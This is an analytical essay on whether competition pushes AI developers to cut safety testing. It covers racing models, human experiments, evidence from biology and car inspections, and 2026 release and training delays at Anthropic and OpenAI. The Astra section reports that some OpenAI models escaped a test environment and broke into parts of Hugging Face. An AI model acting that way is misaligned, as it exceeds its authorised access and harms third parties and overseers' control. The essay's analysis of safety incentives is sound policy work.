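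Even so, a company won't slow down if it expects its rival to race on. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that lets its rival catch up and then has to race anyway earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed, and even that small loss is enough to deter it from slowing. The leader may also race forever if capability starts far above the safety threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

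Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. With a delay of one year and a safety speed of 0.5, it would gain the equivalent of six months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit if an outside evaluator such as METR tracked their internal models. In their model, companies can use this knowledge to check that a rival is holding back and to respond if it isn't. Armstrong found that knowledge is dangerous, but in a model where teams can use it only to judge how much safety to give up.

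### The contest and the shared risk

A company in a race has two reasons to go faster than the companies would choose as a group. It can take a prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates (an externality). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure both. In the model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, and finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

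| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the risk that its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. That gap has two causes, the contest between laboratories and the externality, which is that each laboratory ignores two-thirds of the risk it creates. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing the externality first leaves 39% for the contest to explain. The average is 65%. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. For example,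 a laboratory that ignores much of the risk it creates will take more risk for the same prize.

These results are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which studies scenarios for advanced AI. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split, so the speed of the race is an input to the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the contest would explain 44% of the gap on average and the externality more than half. If the contest were half as decisive, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly stops capability research. A rule that could add at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

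Gan's model offers less reason than Bueno de Mesquita's to expect that one company's restraint will spread. If one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. When one laboratory slows down only slightly, its rivals' response can depend on how large the prize is compared with the value each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down too. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is more than eight times that value, and otherwise they speed up.

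Better safety research also lowers the risk less than one might expect, because the laboratories respond by going faster. If the research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once the laboratories sped up. Something similar could happen with release dates if a developer used faster tests to launch earlier instead of testing more.

### From the speed of development to the date of release

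The basic incentives in these racing models also apply to release. Like a developer that develops quickly, one that releases early takes customers from rivals, while other people bear part of the harm from an accident.

Releasing first usually gains a developer much less than it does in Armstrong's model, where the first team wins and the game ends. A developer that releases a chatbot six weeks early gains six weeks of sales and perhaps some lasting customers, then faces the same rivals at the next launch. Developers should therefore find it easier to keep waiting together than they would in the racing models, unless they believe that a few weeks decide the market, as one Microsoft executive did in 2023.

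Rivals can also respond faster to a release than to a research lead, because a company that is still testing a finished model can release it the next day, while one that is six months behind in research can't catch up at will. Suppose that the payoffs in the original game build up evenly over the three months, and that B releases once A has had the market to itself for a fraction f of that time. A then gets 10f + 5(1 − f), which is more than 8 only if f is above 60%. So A gains by releasing early only if B takes nearly eight weeks or more to respond. Developers whose rivals also have finished models should therefore find it easier to hold off than developers whose rivals are far behind. But if B does respond, it gives up the rest of its own testing.

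A developer delays a release to learn about one particular AI model, whereas in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, slower development gives safety research time to advance. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), is closer to a release decision because its racing states can wait to learn more about a risky technology before using it. Choi and colleagues add that release is itself a way to learn, and that a company can withdraw an unsafe model, though this is true only of hosted models.

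Delaying a release may not reduce the danger described in models of AI races. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can happen while a laboratory is still developing its AI. A developer that doubled its wait before release, but used the unreleased AI internally to speed up its research, could leave that risk as high as before or raise it.

Long buffers may make it harder for developers to pace their research. When Fudenberg and Koh add hidden progress to their analysis, a developer's progress stays hidden from when it builds a model until it deploys it. At a hazard of 0.11 in the example above, pacing breaks down if that period is longer than about four months, and OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the conflict would arise with other numbers too. If developers all agreed to wait longer before release, they would see less of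 each other's progress, unless they also let outsiders examine their unreleased models.

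## Is there evidence that competition makes people and firms less careful?

Game theory predicts that rivals will often take risks that both would rather avoid, but the payoffs in those models are invented. To see how people behave, researchers have paid volunteers to compete against each other, and have compared scientists and businesses facing more competition with those facing less. Most of this evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

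### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them to play rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players did not know which round would be the last.

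The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind had no risk of a setback.

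| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | How often they chose Unsafe | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. At a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe was sensible, because two players who always chose it would do slightly better than two who never did. At 60% and 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would do much worse, yet people still chose it more than half the time. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. People's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict what they did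 in the race.

The prize may explain some of this, because a player could win all of it by being half a step ahead. Against a rival who chooses Safe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same can expect 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once raises that to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%. AI developers rarely gain so much from such a small lead.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%.

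The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes the patterns more likely to have arisen by chance.

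Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The researchers also tested the three risk levels on different dates. About 69% of the participants in the 10% risk group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% risk group, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who took part.

The finding most relevant to AI companies is that people tend to match a rival's risk-taking. Developers might do the same if they learned that a competitor had cut its testing. However, players in the game saw each other's choices after every round, while developers often have to guess how carefully a rival is testing. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Real developers have less reason to be careful than the players had, because their risks can also harm other people.

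### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano.

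People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. People also responded only weakly to the size of the risk, whereas Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano's choices were best predicted by who was ahead. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended mainly on what its rival had just done, which made it the most like people in this respect.

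Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence to the model's instructions describing how the executive it was playing felt about risk. Changing this sentence from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How often a model chooses Unsafe in this game is therefore poor evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

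It is also unclear how well models follow the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models may do better, but they could make sensible-looking choices without understanding the race.

Some theories predict that risk-taking rises with the number of rivals. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so its risk-taking did not rise steadily. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, which makes even this comparison uncertain. People decide when AI companies release their models, so these results are weak evidence about how the companies behave. They are more useful as a warning to researchers who might use language models in place of human volunteers.

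### Biologists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) combined three of these scores into an objective index of quality. They measured speed by the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure.

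Hill and Stein used known features of each protein to predict how often other scientists would cite a paper about it. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams raced each other for about 10% of the promising proteins and 6% of the unpromising ones. Teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. That is roughly enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to the bottom quarter.

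Hill and Stein checked whether promising proteins are harder to work on by looking at structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, so they have less reason to care about being first. If promising proteins were harder, these groups should have struggled with them too. The quality of their structures did fall as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply than other teams'. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which by this measure made other teams finish promising proteins more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of their structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

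A survey experiment supports this explanation. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to scientists in several fields. Those who thought a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

On average, the structural-genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other teams, probably in part because they seldom wrote a paper first. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of care in both biology and AI.

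Biologists resemble AI developers in some important ways. They usually can't see how far their rivals have got, and someone can improve a poor result later. The reward for being first is also fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations. So people may cut corners even when the loser of a race still gets most of the reward. This matters for AI because the lasting gain from releasing first also seems modest.

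A poor protein structure rarely hurts anyone, and a small laboratory has no safety department to object to it. The main cost was that other scientists had to repeat experiments, typically for about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Later work recovered most of the lost quality, but repairing an AI model after release can't undo harm that has already happened.

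### Garages that test cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want to pass, while the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly harms other people. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93%. This is a small effect, equivalent to passing one more car out of every 100 that should fail.

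Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the higher pass rates. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby. At other garages, the effect was concentrated among cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to cheat. It was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had to win customers quickly, responded at least three times as strongly as established ones.

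Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides when another inspection company may enter a local market. This let them compare results for the same vehicles and companies before and after a rival arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a rival entered, the chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so about half as many vehicles failed it. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the rival opened, perhaps because existing companies wanted to be known for easy passes by the time it did.

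Air pollution rose by about 20% at monitoring stations in these markets. Some of that increase may have had another cause, since the government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing. The rise in pass rates is harder to attribute to another cause, because the researchers followed individual vehicles.

The largest change came when a market went from one company to two. Adding more rivals made little difference, which would explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. If AI is similar, adding another frontier developer now would change little, and the biggest loss of caution would have come when a dominant company first faced a serious rival. Google's hurried launch of Bard fits this pattern, though one example is weak evidence.

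The Chilean companies also seem to have faced a prisoner's dilemma. Barahona and colleagues point out that two honest companies would share the same pool of customers as two lenient ones, without the risk of losing their licences. Both would therefore be better off if both were honest, but they became lenient as soon as they had to compete.

Garages that test car emissions are a good comparison for AI developers when the harm falls on outsiders. Someone who wants help with a fraud will prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards, just as the owner of a polluting car prefers a lenient garage. The comparison is poor for faults that harm the users themselves, such as invented facts, because users want to avoid those.

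Garages are small businesses, but the car industry gives some reason to think that competition can also make large, well-known companies behave worse. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each company's market share and by how many similar cars a buyer could choose instead. They relied on statistical models of an existing market, so their finding is weaker evidence of cause than the arrival of new companies in Chile.

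### Deadlines without a rival

Hurry can also reduce care when there is no competitor. The US Food and Drug Administration has deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter and colleagues (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times.

The agency has no rival, so competition between regulators can't explain the result. Pressure to finish on time is a likely cause, but borderline drugs may also take longer to review, in which case the drugs still waiting as a deadline approached would have been riskier regardless of the deadline.

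The closest parallel in AI is when a company's leaders commit to a launch date before testing is complete, as OpenAI's leaders reportedly did with GPT-4o. A developer with no competitors could make the same mistake ahead of a conference or a stock market listing, so competition is only one possible reason when testers complain of too little time.

### When competition improves quality

Competition often makes companies take more care over things that customers notice, such as empty shelves, because customers can go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock when they faced more rivals, although studies of some other businesses found the opposite.

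In Chile, inspections became 26% quicker after a rival arrived. The shorter times could reflect better service or less careful work, and Barahona and colleagues couldn't tell which. They found no improvement in less noticeable things such as cleaning and signs.

Competition should similarly push AI developers to deal quickly with faults that users can see, as Microsoft did with Bing. But users can't easily tell whether developers spent a week or two months looking for dangerous abilities, so developers can shorten that search without losing customers unless something goes wrong publicly.

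Publishing more about testing would help only if customers prefer a carefully tested model. Businesses might, because they could be liable for a model's mistakes or lose their own data. People harmed by someone else's use of a model are often not customers, so they cannot influence developers through what they buy.

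## Can a single developer afford to hold a model back?

A developer that tests for longer than its rivals bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who never become its customers. Developers have sometimes waited anyway. The clearest cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both still among the leading developers. But in some of these cases the developer delayed a release, and in others it delayed training. The two kinds of delay set a developer back in different ways and protect people differently.

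| Model or pause | What the developer delayed | How long | What a rival did around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Release | About six months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release | Up to about a week | OpenAI released GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | Release | 105 days from first internal use to a comparable public model | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
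| Astra, summer 2026 | Training and release | Two weeks for some training, a few weeks for release | Anthropic said it did not need to pause |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Probably training | 11 days | Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down |
| Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Training | At least six weeks | OpenAI called for shared safety standards |

Only a delay in release lengthens a deployment buffer. A delay in training postpones the model's completion and gives engineers time to secure their computers or improve their methods. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Nolan (2026) describes a delay in training, although the article's headline is *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

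### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. In a podcast in early 2026, he emphasised Anthropic's fear that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Both reasons could be true, though he gave them years later.

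Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so a six-month delay implies that it could have released it in about September 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November. The delay therefore kept this kind of chatbot from the public for two or three months. This fits Amodei's own estimate, reported by NDTV, that the world probably gained a few months. For the rest of the delay, Anthropic was still losing potential users, but the public already had a similar product.

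If the anonymous accounts of ChatGPT's launch are right, Anthropic's restraint did not reassure OpenAI, because Altman hurried the product out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. A developer that doesn't know that a competitor is holding a model back may assume that the competitor is about to launch.

Amodei told the podcast that waiting had been very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market. ChatGPT ended up with more than four times as many monthly users as Claude, but that gap may also reflect OpenAI's greater funding in those years and Anthropic's choice to concentrate on business customers. Even OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, so probably no one could have predicted how Claude would have done if it had launched in September 2022.

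### A week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company's red team, which was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, began testing the model in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer.

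After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared and did not need the stronger safeguards that Anthropic's policy required for more dangerous models. Anthropic released it a little later than planned. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

The missed sales were probably small. In April Anthropic was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week, and most of that would have continued during the delay because customers could still use its older models. The company had more to lose from making a bad impression on investors. It was closing a funding round at the time, and Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that the round raised $3.5 billion.

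Bloomberg Businessweek also noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fallen behind their own schedules for their largest models. A week's delay for safety is small compared with the delays developers already accept for technical reasons, and customers may not notice the difference. However, the account of what happened in the hotel room comes mainly from Amodei and reflects well on him.

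### Claude Mythos

Anthropic held Mythos back for much longer. It limited the model to selected partners in April 2026 and released the comparable Fable 5 to the public in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos-class models back from February until stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready.

Part of that period would have passed anyway, since any new model needs some testing. The nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release are a better measure of the extra delay, though Anthropic hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model.

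Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, and for the first three and a half of those months the company offered the public no comparable model. By this rough measure, the hold took up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. But the comparison covers only one skill and one rival, and OpenAI was probably closer.

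Anthropic's staff and partners were using Mythos during that time. In May, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The hold may therefore have cost Anthropic sales without putting it behind technically.

### Astra

With Astra, OpenAI delayed both training and release. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's other models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

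On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI told the government about the delay voluntarily. Astra therefore differs from models that developers have held back at a government's request.

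Anthropic did not follow. A week later, it published a 186-page report on its own safeguards and said a pause was unnecessary if it kept to them, Axios reported. Its next model, Mythos 5.1, came out two days before Astra.

Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the training pause after the Hugging Face incident had delayed the release by a few weeks. OpenAI gave access to Astra's full cyber abilities only to a small group that included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. Everyone else got a version that refused more requests. OpenAI could therefore sell most of the model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones.

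OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gives no total, but estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This cost continues as long as the monitoring does, so it could eventually exceed the cost of a two-week pause.

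OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September. Astra was already reaching users for most of that month, so this was probably a pause in development rather than another delay to Astra's release. Eleven days is too short to show up in sales or market share. That month, Altman told staff he was interested in agreeing on a pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

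### Anthropic's six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

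Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. This may set the company back more than the delay, since those people had been building its models and may not return to that work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects the company to end up less than a month ahead. A six-week delay would then put it behind if rivals kept going and if postponing one training run held up all of Anthropic's progress by the same amount. The second assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic's researchers kept working while the run was postponed.

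### What makes waiting cheaper

A developer can most easily hold a model back when it has a clear lead. If it has the only model that can do a certain job, it may miss some sales by waiting, but its customers have no better alternative. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Mythos. In 2022 it also had a strong model before the public had seen anything like it, but OpenAI was closer behind than Anthropic may have realised. A developer can easily misjudge its lead when rivals hide their models.

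Developers can also serve some customers while the rest wait. Vetting customers works well for a danger such as hacking, because the people with the best reason to use the ability are security teams that a developer can identify. It would work less well for a fault that affects ordinary conversations, since security engineers might never come across it. The restrictions can also shut out people with good reasons to want access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work on finding and fixing software flaws.

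Some buyers pay for reliability. The insurer AIG signed a multiyear contract with Anthropic, and AIG's chief executive told Bloomberg Businessweek that he chose the company for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing sources accurately. A customer like this might forgive a late model more easily than a faulty one. But AIG had tried Anthropic's software for 18 months before the deal, so it was judging a product it knew well rather than how long Anthropic spent on safety testing. Strict safeguards can also lose business. Amodei says that rivals use Anthropic's tight restrictions on biology as a selling point.

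Delaying a release costs a developer less when computing power is scarce. Suppose a developer's servers are already full and it earns $100 million a week from its current model. If customers would pay 20% more for the new model, and it needs the same computing power, a week's delay costs $20 million. A developer with spare servers would lose more, because it could also have taken on new customers. Astra may be an example. About a week after it launched, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use. OpenAI would probably have reached the same limit if it had launched Astra in August.

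### What makes it dearer

The 2022 hold was probably expensive because so few people had a favourite chatbot yet. Millions of people tried ChatGPT first, and many kept it as their main chatbot. A developer that delays an update to a familiar product loses less. Delay is also expensive when a new model can do something valuable that no earlier model could, because the first developer to solve a business's problem tends to keep that customer. The models that most need long testing are often like this, since a large jump in ability can bring new dangers along with new uses.

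Developers face extra pressure while they are raising money. Anthropic was still negotiating with investors during the Claude 3.7 Sonnet check. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had already collected $81 billion from the largest stock market listing on record by the time it announced its six-week delay. If investors had disliked the delay, the share price would have fallen, but Anthropic would have kept the money.

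Staff can push a developer to release a model sooner or to hold it back. Researchers like to work on the newest models, but OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause.

### Did sales suffer?

Sales figures give little sign that these holds did lasting damage, except perhaps the first:

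| Hold | What happened afterwards | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude | ChatGPT became far larger | OpenAI had more money, and Anthropic focused on businesses |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year in April 2025, double the rate four months earlier | Fast growth in AI tools for programmers |
| Claude Mythos | By August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue | Demand for its other models |
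| Astra | High demand led OpenAI to stop new Pro subscriptions | Limited computing power |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened | Rumours of a breakthrough |

None of these results shows what would have happened without the hold. Kahn (2026) reported the $65 billion figure two months after Fable 5 came out. Dubach puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $10 billion a year after its first three years of sales, so the company was growing extremely fast. At $65 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a week, losing 5% of sales during a nine-week hold would have cost Anthropic about $560 million. That is a lot of money, but an outsider could not detect the loss in revenue that had multiplied several times.

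The rise in Anthropic's share price is just as hard to interpret. Investors may have welcomed the delay, perhaps because they think an accident would set the company back more than six weeks. But Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and investors who believed them might have bought shares regardless of the delay. Amodei also published a plan for regulation in the same essay. One morning's price change isn't enough to determine how much each of these contributed.

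The known cases are also a biased sample. A developer is most likely to hold back a model when it can afford to, and a company short of money may release early without telling anyone that it considered waiting. The known holds therefore probably cost less than a typical hold would. They also come from only two companies, both of which could raise billions of dollars, so we can learn little from them about what would happen to a smaller developer that waited three months while its rivals launched.

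Better evidence would come from customers. A developer could ask those who left during a hold what they switched to and whether they would have stayed for the new model. It could also compare customers who had early access with similar ones who didn't. Anthropic could in principle do this with its Mythos partners, but it chose them for their work on important software, so they are unlikely to resemble its other customers.

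### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that a careful developer can change what its rivals do. He calls this the "race to the top". When one company shows that a safety practice is workable, competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to copy it.

His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This could work for deployment buffers too, because researchers who move between companies often know how long a developer tested a model, even though customers can't see it.

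Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In October 2026, he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially while making AI safer, including the Mythos hold, strict safeguards on biology and support for a California safety law. He had a reason to choose favourable examples, because he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill.

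Past holds give the argument some support. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to vetted organisations, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos five months earlier. OpenAI may have copied a practice Anthropic had shown to be workable. But it had also found a similar danger in its own model and had just had a serious security incident, so it might have done the same without Anthropic's example. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's overall strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

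In other episodes, one developer's restraint did not lead its rival to hold back. Anthropic held back a model in 2022, but OpenAI did not wait. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution, said that it did not need to pause. In Gan's model of an AI race, one laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a rule that binds everyone.

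Amodei acknowledges that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad exchange because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic's strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has so far and still set an example.

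Anthropic's commercial record also complicates Amodei's claim of sacrifice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. This doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because a company can be in the lead and still have given up a larger one, but it does suggest that Anthropic could afford the sacrifices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes gives up a lot to do the right thing and at other times disappoints him deeply.

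### Are the delays too short to matter?

The AI Futures Project modeled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2*, reports that in the model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, and a run that begins in January can use whatever its researchers learn before then.

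If this is right, it also weakens the claim that the delay is a large sacrifice. A company whose progress slows by three days loses very little of its lead, even if one product comes out six weeks late. The estimate is less relevant to the other benefits Amodei hopes for. If Anthropic makes the model's weights harder to steal before training it, the delay could be worthwhile even if it hardly slows the arrival of new capabilities.

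Lifland supports much of what Amodei proposes, but believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. No American company could slow down for that long alone, because its lead over Chinese developers is much shorter.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström mainly attacks Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but won't adopt one unless his rivals do too. Häggström replies that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

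Anthropic said in June that if one company stopped alone, it would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the example of a developer that believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. That developer would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

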